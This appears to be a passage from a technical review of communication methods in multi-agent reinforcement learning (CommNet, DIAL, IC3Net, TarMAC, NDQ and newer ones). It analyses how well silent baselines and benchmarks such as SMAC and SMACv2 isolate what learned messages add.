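With the silent baselines, agent B has to guess in the coin game because its policy has no access to what A sees. A communicating method gives the policy an extra input computed from what teammates have seen. CommNet (2016) is the oldest such method that papers still regularly use as a baseline, and most later designs change one part of it.

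### CommNet

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, give all J agents copies of the same network. At each time step the agents go through four stages:

1. An encoder r turns agent j's observation sⱼ into a list of numbers, its hidden state hⱼ⁰ = r(sⱼ). The incoming message cⱼ⁰ is zero.
2. Each agent updates its hidden state from its current state and the message it has received: hⱼⁱ⁺¹ = fⁱ(hⱼⁱ, cⱼⁱ).
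3. Each agent receives the average of the others' new states: cⱼⁱ⁺¹ = (1/(J−1)) Σₖ≠ⱼ hₖⁱ⁺¹. Stages 2 and 3 repeat for K rounds.
4. A decoder q turns the final state hⱼᴷ into a probability for each action, and the agent samples one.

In CommNet, each agent broadcasts its hidden state as its message. In the simplest version, f is a single layer, hⱼⁱ⁺¹ = σ(H hⱼⁱ + C cⱼⁱ), and all agents share the learned weights H and C.

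Suppose three agents have hidden states of one number each, with H = 1, C = 0.5 and a function σ that leaves positive numbers unchanged. One round then gives:

| Agent | Hidden state | Average of the others | New hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2 + 6)/2 = 4 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 |
| 2 | 2 | (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 | 2 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 3.75 |
| 3 | 6 | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 | 6 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 |

Agent 1 would also receive 4 if its teammates' states were 4 and 4, or 0 and 8, so the average loses information. Real hidden states are longer (50 or 128 numbers in the original experiments), and the network can learn to put different facts in different positions. If each location in the traffic junction has its own position in the hidden state, and each car marks the position for its location, the average still shows which locations are occupied, but not which car is where. With only two agents, the average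 is the teammate's hidden state, so no information is lost.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also describe a local version, in which an agent averages only the states of agents within range, and a version that feeds the original encoding hⱼ⁰ into every round. In the recurrent version, time steps replace the rounds. At every step, the agents apply the same module, which can be an LSTM, and then act. A message therefore affects its receivers' actions one step after the sender wrote it. That would be too late in the coin game, where B has to answer immediately. The version with two rounds per time step can solve that game.

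### Training through the channel

CommNet learns by a policy gradient. After an episode, the parameters θ change by

Δθ = Σₜ { ∇ log p(a(t) | s(t), θ) · (R(t) − b(s(t), θ)) − α ∇ (R(t) − b(s(t), θ))² }

Here s(t) contains every agent's observation, a(t) contains every agent's action, R(t) is the reward still to come, and b is the network's estimate of R(t). The first term makes actions more likely when they led to more reward than expected. The second term, weighted by α = 0.03, improves the estimate.

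Agent 1's action depends on its teammates' hidden states, so this gradient also reaches the weights that produced those states. It gets there by backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight affects a network's output. In the worked round, raising agent 3's state by 1 raises agent 1's new state by 0.25. If agent 1's action was rewarded and a higher state would make that action more likely, agent 3's network receives a quarter of the gradient at agent 1's new state and learns to send a larger number in the same situation. The sender does not have to try out different messages to find which ones earn a reward.

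### One controller with restricted wiring

Sukhbaatar and colleagues treat the whole team as a single controller that maps all the observations to all the actions. The worked round is one multiplication of the three hidden states by this table of weights:

| | From agent 1 | From agent 2 | From agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To agent 1** | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **To agent 2** | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| **To agent 3** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

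With longer hidden states, each entry in the weight matrix becomes a block of weights, with H on the diagonal and C/(J−1) everywhere else. An ordinary central network could put any weights in any block. For ten agents with 50 hidden units each, one layer of such a network has 250,000 weights, while CommNet has 5,000 and can reuse them for a team of any size.

Because of this restriction, the table treats agents alike, so two agents with identical inputs keep identical hidden states in every round. In the doors game, they would do no better than agents that share a network but don't communicate, and they too need an agent number as an input.

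Calling CommNet a decentralised baseline is therefore only partly right. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018) describe it in *TarMAC* as centralised in both training and testing, though they add that it could in principle run decentralised, since each agent needs only its own state and the average message. A comparison table in the same paper lists its execution as decentralised. Zhu and colleagues note that copies of the network can act separately only if every agent can communicate instantly with every other. The version with several rounds is especially demanding because no agent can act until all the rounds are complete. If each number takes 32 bits, an agent with 50 hidden numbers broadcasts 1,600 bits per round, whereas the coin game needs one bit.

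CommNet is closer to a team with a free and perfect channel, which amounts to a single decision-maker, than to QMIX or MAPPO. If it beats a baseline without communication, the extra information may explain the whole difference. A method that matches CommNet's score while sending only a few bits does so with a much narrower channel.

### RIAL and DIAL

Foerster and colleagues published two methods in the same year for channels that carry only a few bits. Both start from DRQN with independent learners and deliver messages to teammates at the next time step.

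In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a message is a second kind of action. The network outputs one value for each ordinary action and one for each possible message, and the agent picks from the two sets separately. With 10 actions and 16 messages, the network has 26 outputs instead of the 160 required to cover every combination. Foerster and colleagues turned off replay memory, since stored experiences go out of date as teammates learn, and found this essential for performance.

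An agent in RIAL learns about its messages only through the reward, so a pair can easily get stuck in babbling. In a two-step version of the coin game, A can send a bit before B answers. If B ignores the bit at first, A earns 0.5 on average whichever bit it sends, so it has no incentive to use different bits for heads and tails.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) gives the sender more to learn from. During training, the message is a real number m that goes straight from the sender's network into the receiver's, so the receiver's error can flow back to the sender. Suppose B's random starting weights make it value "heads" at 0.5 + 0.1m and "tails" at 0.5 − 0.1m, and A currently sends m = 0. When the coin shows heads, there are two cases:

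- B answers "heads" and earns 1. Its estimate of 0.5 was too low, and a higher m would have raised it.
- B answers "tails" and earns 0. Its estimate of 0.5 was too high, and a higher m would have lowered it.

In both cases the gradient pushes A to send a higher number on heads and, by the same reasoning, a lower one on tails. A therefore starts to distinguish the two sides before B has learned anything about the message. Foerster and colleagues make this argument with a slightly different game, in which the sender's error in RIAL also averages zero.

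After training, the agents have to use the real channel, so the sender converts its message m to a single bit, 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise. A network trained on exact real numbers could encode far more than one bit in m and lose most of it in this conversion. To prevent this, DIAL adds random noise to m during training and passes the result through the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. With noise of ±2, m = 0 arrives as anything from 0.12 to 0.88, while m = 6 arrives as 0.98 or more. Only large positive or negative messages get through reliably, so the network learns to send those, and converting them to bits then changes little.

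DIAL and CommNet both need centralised training, in which gradients pass between agents. When the agents act, DIAL needs only the narrow channel that the task provides, so it is more decentralised than CommNet.

### IC3Net: when to speak

CommNet's agents broadcast at every step. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), a review of 29 publications, describes the field's move from such fully connected schemes towards selective ones and finds that no design is best for every task.

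IC3Net, from Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, adds a gate to the recurrent CommNet. A small network reads each agent's hidden state and sets gₖ to 1 (send) or 0 (stay silent) for the next step. The incoming message becomes

cⱼᵗ⁺¹ = (1/(J−1)) C Σₖ≠ⱼ gₖᵗ⁺¹ hₖᵗ⁺¹

The gate's on-off choice has no gradient, so the gate learns by trial and error, as if sending were an action. Silent agents still count in the divisor. In the three-agent example, if agent 3 stays silent, the average that agent 1 receives falls from 4 to (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and agent 1 cannot distinguish silence from a state of zero.

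IC3Net also trains each agent on its own reward instead of the team's. This lets it work when agents compete, and it gives each agent more information about its own contribution. In fully cooperative tasks, preliminary tests by Singh and colleagues suggested that fixing the gate open is better, because the agents almost always need to communicate and training is faster. If IC3Net beats CommNet on such a task, the reason may therefore be the individual rewards rather than the gate.

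Ten years after CommNet, both methods are still used as baselines. *When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) compares them with a variant of IC3Net that replaces the learned gate with a fixed rule. Each agent keeps a "belief", a set of probabilities over eight learned categories, and sends a message to a teammate only if the two agents' previous beliefs differ by more than a threshold. To apply the rule, however, an agent has to know its teammate's belief, so those eight numbers must also be transmitted.

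### TarMAC: whom to heed

Das and colleagues replace CommNet's plain average with a weighted one. In TarMAC, each message has a signature kᵢ, which indicates the kind of agent it is meant for, and a value vᵢ, which holds the content. The receiver j computes a query qⱼ from its own hidden state and compares it with every signature:

αⱼᵢ = softmax(qⱼ · kᵢ / √d), cⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢ vᵢ

where d is the length of the signature. The weights αⱼᵢ add up to 1, and a message gets a high weight if its signature matches the query. This is the attention mechanism that language models also use. Suppose the three agents send the values 1, 2 and 6, and agent 1's scaled scores for them are 0, 0 and 2. The weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so agent 1 receives about 5.0, most of it from agent 3. An agent also attends to its own message, which lets it largely ignore the others when it needs nothing from them.

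TarMAC's agents still broadcast every message, so attention saves no bandwidth. In the original experiments, each message had 16 numbers for the signature and 32 for the value. TarMAC can also run several rounds of messages before each action, which requires instant communication, as in CommNet. Unlike CommNet, it trains with a centralised critic that sees all agents' hidden states and actions. Measuring the effect of attention alone therefore requires comparing TarMAC with a version that averages the messages, as Das and colleagues do in some of their tests.

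### NDQ: how little to say

*Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents NDQ, which adds messages to QMIX. Agent i writes a separate message for each teammate j, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean μᵢⱼ depends on i's history and whose variance is always 1. Agent j's value estimates then depend on its own history and the messages it receives, and QMIX's mixing network still combines the estimates. This removes one of QMIX's limits, because B's ranking of "heads" and "tails" in the coin game can now change with A's message, but the monotonicity constraint remains.

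Training minimises QMIX's usual error plus a weighted penalty on the messages with two parts:

penalty = (error in predicting j's action from j's history and messages) + β · KL

The first part is small if the messages tell j what it needs to know to choose its action. It uses an extra network to predict the action j would choose if it knew everyone's history. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the message distribution is from a standard normal distribution, which carries no information. Since the variance is fixed at 1, the KL term is half the sum of the squared means. A number with mean 0 adds nothing to the loss and one with mean 3 adds 4.5β, so the sender keeps a mean away from zero only if that helps the receiver enough. After training, the agents drop the numbers whose means are near zero, and the receiver fills in zeros.

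The weight β controls how much the agents communicate. Wang and colleagues tried three values in a task with three sensors, where sensor 1 needs to know whether sensor 3 has seen a target. With β = 1, no sensor sent any messages. With β = 0.001, sensor 3 learned to send sensor 1 a single number, and the sensors sent no other messages. With β = 0.00001, sensor 2 also sent a redundant message. The StarCraft experiments used β = 0.00001.

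NDQ without its messages is essentially QMIX, which makes QMIX a natural no-communication baseline for it. CommNet and TarMAC differ from NDQ in their learning algorithms as well as their messages, so Wang and colleagues also compared NDQ with a version of QMIX that uses TarMAC's attention.

### Newer rivals

Recent papers often add baselines from 2022 to 2024. *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with MASIA, and *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MASIA and T2MAC alongside TarMAC and NDQ.

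- MASIA, a 2022 method that Guan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation*, extended to learning from stored data, pools all the agents' observations into one summary, trains it to reconstruct the global state and predict later summaries, and lets each agent weight the parts it needs.
- CACOM, from Li and Zhang (2023), in *Context-aware Communication for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, has each agent broadcast a short description of its situation, to which teammates send individual, compressed replies or none at all.
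- T2MAC, from Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *T2MAC*, sends each teammate evidence about which action to take, keeps only the links that make the receiver clearly less uncertain, and combines the evidence by a fixed rule with no learned weights.

Two designs from 2026 change the content of the messages. The method in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* trains messages to help predict the agents' next observations and runs on top of VDN or QMIX. In *HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026), the receiver asks for a type of information, and the chosen teammate returns the matching part of its observation unchanged.

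## Which comparison isolates what the messages add?

Papers often support a new communicating method by showing that it outscores QMIX or MADDPG. This is weak evidence about the messages, because the methods usually differ in many other ways. Zhao and colleagues trained HiComm on three learning algorithms in SMACv2, a version of SMAC with random teams and starting positions. In the scenario with Protoss units, IPPO teams won 53% of their battles without messages and 69% with HiComm's. Silent QMIX teams, which send no messages, also won 69%. HiComm on IPPO therefore scores 16 percentage points higher than silent IPPO but no higher than silent QMIX. HiComm on QMIX won 78%, which is 9 points more than silent QMIX and 25 more than silent IPPO.

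A communicating method and a silent baseline can differ in at least six ways besides the messages:

- Learning rule. QMIX learns action values from stored experience, while CommNet trains a policy on fresh episodes.
- Information in training. QMIX's mixing network sees the global state and MADDPG's critics see every observation, while independent learners see only their own.
- Memory. The original MADDPG actors had none, and many newer methods use a recurrent network.
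- Network size. A communicating agent needs extra layers to write and read messages.
- Extra training objectives. NDQ also learns to predict a teammate's action, and MASIA to reconstruct the global state.
- Tuning. Researchers may search for good settings for their own method and run its rivals on default ones.

### The same network, retrained without messages

The most direct control is to train the team from scratch with the same network, learning rule and settings, but with every incoming message replaced by zeros. The team can then learn to act without messages.

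Sukhbaatar and colleagues used this control in CommNet's first test, a game with five levers. In each round, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each pull a lever simultaneously, and the reward is proportional to the number of different levers pulled. Each agent sees only its own identity number. With messages, the agents can compare numbers, and the lowest can take the first lever, the next lowest the second, and so on.

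CommNet's agents pulled 94% of the levers after reinforcement learning and 99% after supervised training with the sorted solution as the target. Control agents that could not communicate pulled 59% under both training methods, so the messages appear to add 35 and 40 percentage points, respectively.

The paper gives no score for random play, but it is easy to calculate. A given lever stays untouched if all five agents choose one of the other four, which has a probability of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328. The average share of levers that random agents pull is therefore

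1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.672

The silent control did worse than chance. An average over 500 rounds has a standard error of only about 0.006, so bad luck in testing does not explain the result. The control must have used the levers unevenly. For example, a team that spread its choices over only four of the five levers would score 0.61.

The best silent team assigns 100 of the 500 identity numbers to each lever and scores 0.674, barely better than chance. A perfect channel would raise the score to 1, so communication can add at most about 0.33 in this game. Both measured gains over the control are larger than that. CommNet beat the best silent team by 0.27 with reinforcement learning and by 0.32 with supervision. Messages account for most of each measured gain, but about 0.08 of each comes from the control scoring below the best silent team.

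Ten years later, silent controls still fail in this way. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained simulated robots on a task in which a drone sees which of four sectors holds the goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The silent team scored 0.000 over 25 seeds. Chauhan and Bera attribute this to the silent learners having settled on the shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide training. A scripted controller with no messages scored 0.242, close to the one in four that a vehicle would get by always driving to the same sector. Chauhan and Bera therefore measure the gain from learned messages against the scripted controller, which reduces the gain from 0.98 to 0.74.

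A retrained silent network is a fair control only if it learned its own task reasonably well. Comparing it with random play, a simple scripted rule and other silent algorithms can reveal that it didn't.

### Matching memory and size

CommNet's traffic junction experiments show how much the type of network matters. Up to ten cars cross a four-way junction on a 14 × 14 grid. Each car sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it but can send messages to all other cars, and an episode fails if any cars collide within 40 steps. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each combination of controller and network five times. The table shows failure rates in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

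| Network | Silent | CommNet | Discrete messages | One fully connected network for all cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 2.2 ± 0.6 | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 12.5 ± 4.4 |
| Simple recurrent | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 7.6 ± 1.4 | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 34.8 ± 19.7 |
| LSTM | 9.4 ± 5.6 | 1.6 ± 1.0 | 8.4 ± 3.4 | 4.8 ± 2.4 |

With feed-forward networks, CommNet's messages cut failures from 20.6% to 2.2%. Switching to LSTMs cut failures to 9.4% even without messages. Comparing CommNet with an LSTM to a feed-forward team without messages would therefore show a 19.0-point improvement, of which 11.2 points come from the LSTM and 7.8 from the messages. When both teams use LSTMs, the messages reduce failures by a factor of about six, from 9.4% to 1.6%.

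Memory may not explain the whole effect of the LSTM either. A simple recurrent network also has memory, but the silent team that used one failed about as often as the feed-forward team. An LSTM layer has roughly four times as many weights as a simple recurrent layer of the same width, so its size may have helped too.

A harder version has four connected junctions and up to 20 cars. Here the silent team failed in 26.9 ± 6.0% of episodes and CommNet in 22.5 ± 6.1%. The 4.4-point gap is smaller than the spread of either method, and its standard error is about 3.8 points with five runs per method. Both teams used simple recurrent networks. The paper reports no LSTM results for this version, so it is unclear whether a silent team with an LSTM would have beaten CommNet.

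Other studies remove part of the network along with the messages. Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023), in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, tested CommNet-style agents in a game where each agent must say how many others share its label. They note that their silent agents have a smaller network because they lack the communication layer. This probably makes little difference in their game, because with two teammates the best silent answer is always "one", which is right half the time, and even a tiny network can learn that. The missing layer could matter in a more complex task. *MDGAM-Based Cooperative Task Scheduling for Communication-Constrained Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has the same weakness, because its version without messages drops the whole decoder that generates them.

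Pina, Artaud and colleagues (2024), in *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a larger network can make up for missing messages. They conclude that agents do not always need to communicate and that researchers must account for network size when adding communication.

They also found a problem with agents that share no parameters. If such an agent learns only from its own observations and its teammates' messages, the network that produces its messages receives no gradient and keeps its random starting weights. They fix this by also feeding each agent its own message. This gives the agent a second network for processing its own observation, so a matched silent control should keep the agent's own message and remove only its teammates'.

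The silent control also needs any extra training objective that the communicating agents have. The 2025 paper *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains agents on a language objective and lets them communicate in that language. It also includes agents that learn the language but send nothing. The objective improved performance both for these silent agents and for agents that received perfect messages from an oracle. If the silent agents had been trained without the objective, its benefit would have been counted as a gain from communication.

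### One learner for every method

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Representational Communication for Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control* (Bokade, Jin and Amato, 2023) builds all the learned methods on QMIX, so they share a learning rule. Each agent is a traffic light that sees 50 metres of each incoming lane. The table shows the mean queue length (lower is better) on an artificial grid of 16 junctions and on a model of a district of Bologna.

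| Method | Grid | Bologna |
|---|---|---|
| Silent QMIX | 29.6 | 35.7 |
| QMIX with DIAL's messages | 22.2 | 35.1 |
| QMIX with TarMAC's messages | 23.5 | 34.3 |
| NDQ | 47.9 | 19.9 |
| QRC-TSC (the paper's new method) | 7.8 | 14.7 |
| Max pressure (a traditional control rule) | 24.3 | 39.5 |

Since the learner is the same, we can attribute the differences to the messages and the components that produce them. DIAL's and TarMAC's messages shortened the queues on the grid but made almost no difference in Bologna. NDQ's queues on the grid, by contrast, were much longer than silent QMIX's, which suggests that its agents learned worse.

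Using the same learner for both teams does not guarantee a strong silent team. Max pressure, which is listed as using no communication, had shorter queues on the grid than silent QMIX. If max pressure can run on the same sensors as the agents, DIAL's gain on the grid is 2.1 vehicles over max pressure, rather than 7.5 over silent QMIX.

Bokade and colleagues also tuned the methods unequally. They used their software library's default settings for all the methods, but searched for good values for the settings that only QRC-TSC has. NDQ's poor result on the grid might therefore come from its settings, since the weight of its message penalty strongly affects what its agents send.

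The ranking can also depend on the learner. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt CACOM and T2MAC on the same learners as HiComm. In one task, CAGE Challenge 4, six attacking agents spread through a simulated company network against a fixed defence. T2MAC scored higher than HiComm on this task with IPPO (1,623 to 1,527), but HiComm scored higher with MAPPO (1,941 to 1,554).

Chauhan and Bera rebuilt seven published methods on one network with the same limit of two bits per decision. In the drone task, all seven succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, so their results were too close to rank clearly. They then tested two of the strongest on a harder task, in which two robot arms move a bar and only one of them knows the target. RIAL scored 0.69, compared with 0.49 with no messages and 0.56 for Chauhan and Bera's own learned channel.

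### Removing messages from a trained team

A control that takes less compute leaves training alone and changes the messages only during testing. Researchers can replace the messages with zeros or random messages, or shuffle them so that each agent receives real messages from another moment or episode. If the network never saw zeros in training, the score can fall simply because the input is unfamiliar. Random messages may be valid but rare. Shuffling keeps the usual mix of messages and breaks only their connection to the current situation.

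All three variants measure how much the trained team relies on its messages, which can differ greatly from what the messages add. For example, in the coin game where B has a hint that is right 90% of the time, B may learn to ignore the hint and follow A's message if that message is always right. The team then scores 1.0, and random messages reduce its score to 0.5. But a silent team trained from scratch would use the hint and score 0.9, so the messages add only 0.1, not the 0.5 measured by the test.

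Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used both kinds of control on their method, MARL-CPC. In one task, only one of two agents sees whether the correct answer is left or right. Each agent earns 1 for a correct answer and −0.1 for a wrong one. Without messages, the uninformed agent can only guess, so the combined reward averages at most 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. MARL-CPC came close to the maximum of 2 and did about as well as agents that shared all their observations. Silent agents trained from scratch scored well below that.

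Yoshida and Taniguchi then replaced the trained agents' messages with random values or zeros, and performance fell significantly over 100 trials. In this task, removing the messages after training and retraining without them should lead to the same conclusion, because the uninformed agent has no other hint. Random messages are a better test than zeros because each normal message is a row of numbers containing a single 1, so the agents never saw a row of zeros in training.

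A small drop is also hard to interpret. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), the researchers set all of a trained team's messages to 0, which was also one of the two messages the agents normally sent. Success fell from 89.4% to 88.6% on a grid the agents could see completely, and from 31.9% to 30.3% on one they could see only partly. The researchers conclude that the agents actively use their messages, but these numbers show at most that the agents rely on them slightly. The team failed more than two thirds of the time on the partly hidden grid, so better messages might have helped a lot.

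Forcing a team to communicate more than it did in training has a similar problem. Bokade and colleagues made their trained traffic lights send everything, nothing or a random selection. The learned selection worked best, and in Bologna sending everything worked worst, which they take as a strong sign that constant communication can hurt performance. But the lights there had learned to send only about 63% of their message bits, so the full messages were unfamiliar, and only lights trained with full messages would test this fairly.

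*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) tests agents that each control some of the joints of a simulated robot and learn mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator of the task. In one set of runs, the agents exchanged messages inside the world model but acted without them in the real task, both while collecting data and in the final evaluation. On the HalfCheetah robot, the mean reward of three runs fell from 2,527 to 982, with a standard deviation of 1,303 among the runs without messages. On a four-legged robot split among four agents, it did not fall (1,574 with messages and 1,657 without).

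Shmueli and Shperberg point out that this experiment removes messages only after training, and that training a model without messages would test whether a task needs them. The HalfCheetah result may therefore mean that the task needs communication, or only that these agents learned to depend on it.

### The share of the gap closed

A gain of 951 reward points is hard to judge without knowing how much there was to gain. If we have a silent floor and a full-observation ceiling, we can calculate

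share of the gap closed = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Zhao and colleagues provide both for HiComm. The floor is the same learner with its message inputs set to zero, and the ceiling gives each agent all its teammates' observations. In the network-attack task with MAPPO, the floor is 990, HiComm scores 1,941 and the ceiling is 2,110, so the share is

(1,941 − 990) / (2,110 − 990) = 951 / 1,120 ≈ 85%

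The same formula gives 63% for CACOM and 50% for T2MAC. With IPPO, however, the floor is 1,436 and the ceiling is 1,763, so HiComm (1,527) closes only 28% of the gap and T2MAC (1,623) closes 57%.

The 85% share is measured from a floor that is too low. Silent MAPPO and silent IPPO agents have the same information when they act, so silent IPPO's score of 1,436 shows that a silent team can earn at least that much in this task. Using that score as the floor for HiComm on MAPPO reduces the gain from 951 to 505 and the share from 85% to 75%. The other 446 points of the original gain came from silent MAPPO's failure to learn what silent IPPO learned.

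The share is also unstable when the gap is small. In Zhao and colleagues' football task with IPPO, HiComm closes 67% of the gap in reward. Over 32 test matches, the floor won 16 (50%), HiComm won 18 (56%) and the ceiling won 19 (59%). One more win would raise HiComm's share of the gap in wins to 100%, and one fewer would lower it to 33%. The paper reports a single average for each method, with no spread across seeds.

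The share can be negative. In the Protoss scenario with QMIX, silent teams had a reward of 16.3 and the ceiling was 17.8, but CACOM scored 14.5, for a share of −120%. A negative share means the communicating team learned worse than the silent one, and it doesn't measure the value of the channel.

The ceiling also depends on how well the agents learn. CommNet's experiments included a fully connected network that controlled all the agents and saw all their observations, so in principle it could do anything that CommNet can. In a combat task with five agents on each side, it did worse than the silent team, winning 17.7% of battles compared with 34.2% when both used feed-forward networks, and 2.9% compared with 37.3% when both used simple recurrent networks. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents that sent their raw observations also did worse than all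 the variants that communicated in language.

Chauhan and Bera add a control, a hand-written sender that uses the same two bits per decision as the learned one. In the task with two robot arms, silent teams scored 0.494, learned messages 0.562, the hand-written sender 0.936 and an unrestricted channel 0.984. The learned messages closed 14% of the gap between silence and the unrestricted channel, a gain that was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), and the hand-written ones closed 90%. Two bits were therefore enough to close most of the gap, and the learned team's problem was finding a good code. The learned team reached 0.857 when it started with a receiver that had been trained with the hand-written sender.

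### Changing what the agents can see

If messages help by supplying information that agents lack, their advantage should grow as the agents see less. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested this in the traffic junction by varying how far each car could see. CommNet's advantage over the silent team grew as the range of vision decreased, and with no vision its cars still got through without a collision 90% of the time. This test requires training a new pair of teams for each range, but one badly trained control is less likely to explain a steady trend than a single gap.

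The combat task showed a different pattern. When the agents' view widened from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 cells, the silent team's win rate rose from 34.2% to 60.5% and CommNet's from 44.5% to 73.0%. The gap grew from 10.3 to 12.5 points, but this change means little because CommNet's results with the narrow view varied so much (a standard deviation of 13.4 points). The wider view raised the silent team's win rate by 26.3 points, more than twice what messages added at either view size.

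## Do the test tasks need communication or coordination?

Wang and colleagues built a small task, Independent Search, as a check on NDQ. Two agents look for landmarks in separate rooms for 100 steps, and neither can affect the other's reward, so communication has no value by design. QMIX without communication, TarMAC, NDQ and QMIX with TarMAC's messages all earned an average of 96.0, so this tie does not count against the communicating methods.

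On most tasks, nobody knows in advance how much communication helps, and a tie with a silent baseline has several possible causes. Messages may not help on the task, the communicating team may have failed to learn a useful code, or the score may be too coarse to show the gain. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) compares episode length instead of reward on its FindGoal task, because agents can succeed there without messages but do better with them. *CooperBench* (2026) finds that pairs of coding agents built on language models do not do significantly better with a message tool than without one, and attributes this to the agents' repetitive messages, unanswered questions and false statements. Deciding between these causes requires evidence about the task itself.

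### Battles won without looking

If a task always starts in the same state and its rules involve no chance, a fixed sequence of joint actions is optimal. Each agent can memorise its own part of that sequence and choose its actions by time step alone. Without communicating, the team then does as well as a central controller that sees everything, so the value of communication is zero, however little each agent can see.

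SMAC comes close to this case on many maps, because every battle on a map starts with the same units in the same positions. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained MAPPO and QMIX agents with open-loop policies, which received only the time step and the agent's number. It compared them with closed-loop agents that also received the usual observations. Both kinds used the global state during training.

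SMAC's map names list the units, so on 3s5z each side has three Stalkers and five Zealots. On that map and several others, including 2s3z and 1c3s5z, open-loop MAPPO won as often as closed-loop MAPPO. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m it won much less often than closed-loop MAPPO, but still had high win rates. Open-loop MAPPO learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, where open-loop QMIX did well. Neither algorithm found a good open-loop policy on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 5m_vs_6m, but at least one did on all the other maps.

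The open-loop agents still received SMAC's action mask, a list of the actions an agent can currently take. An attack appears on the list only when that enemy is within range, so the agents always knew which enemies they could hit. Some of their success may therefore come from reacting to the battle. This weakens the claim that the battles are predictable, but it gives little reason to think agents need to communicate, because every baseline without communication on SMAC gets the same mask.

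A second test by Ellis and colleagues avoids the question of what the agents could see. They took trained QMIX teams, blanked out every feature of the observations and the state, and trained a new network to predict the team value from what was left, little more than the time step. Its error was 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%. So on most maps, QMIX's estimate of how a battle would go depended mainly on how long it had lasted.

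Other researchers have found the same lack of hidden information. In *GlobeDiff* (2026), MAPPO's win rate on the original SMAC tasks fell by only 0.03 as the agents' sight range narrowed. *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication* (2024) rejects SMAC as a test of communication because open-loop policies can solve many of its maps. A tie with QMIX on 3s5z is therefore almost no evidence of whether a new communication method's messages help.

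### What the redesign fixed

Ellis and colleagues' replacement, SMACv2, changes three things:

- It draws each team at random. Every race has three unit types, two of which appear with probability 45% each and a special one with probability 10%.
- It randomises the starting positions. Either the two armies mirror each other across the map, or the enemies surround the agents' units along the diagonals.
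- It gives each unit type its true sight and attack range from StarCraft II, with a minimum attack range of 2, where SMAC had used the same ranges for all.

SMACv2 has 15 scenarios, five for each of the three races, with between 5 and 20 agents. After 10 million training steps with three seeds, the open-loop policy did not play well on any of them, even those where QMIX and MAPPO won often. Blanking out the features raised the prediction error by at most 7% of the average value on the original maps, but by at least 12% on the SMACv2 maps. Random starting positions account for much of the difference, since MAPPO won close to 100% of its battles when Ellis and colleagues removed them.

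An agent in SMACv2 therefore has to look at the battle, but it may not need anything from its teammates. Ellis and colleagues define a stricter condition, meaningful partial observability, in which one agent observes something that matters to another agent's choice and that the other agent neither knows nor can infer. SMACv2 meets this condition only weakly. Agents without memory did worse than recurrent ones but still learned reasonable policies, and Ellis and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is handling many different battles.

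*AgentMixer* (2024) estimates the performance ceiling on SMACv2. MAPPO agents that received the full state even when acting did about as well as agents with ordinary observations, which leaves little room for messages to improve performance. This estimate comes from trained networks, so it may be too low.

Ellis and colleagues added the Extended Partial Observability (EPO) challenge, which does hide important information. The first agent to see an enemy can keep seeing it. When that enemy comes into a teammate's range, the teammate has a probability p of being able to see it, and otherwise never sees it. At p = 1 nothing extra is hidden, and at p = 0 only the first agent can see the enemy.

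At first, results for p = 0 and p = 1 barely differed. Agents still had the action mask, and in fights of five agents against five enemies, more basic difficulties meant that the choice of target mattered little. Ellis and colleagues then removed the mask and switched to six agents against five enemies. Teams came close to solving the task in several cases at p = 1 but struggled at p = 0. The gap is a rough estimate of how much sharing sightings could help, although EPO has no message channel and agents must signal through their behaviour. Hiding information from agents is evidently not enough to make a task need communication, because other parts of the interface, such as the action mask, may reveal it.

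### An audit of 37 scenarios

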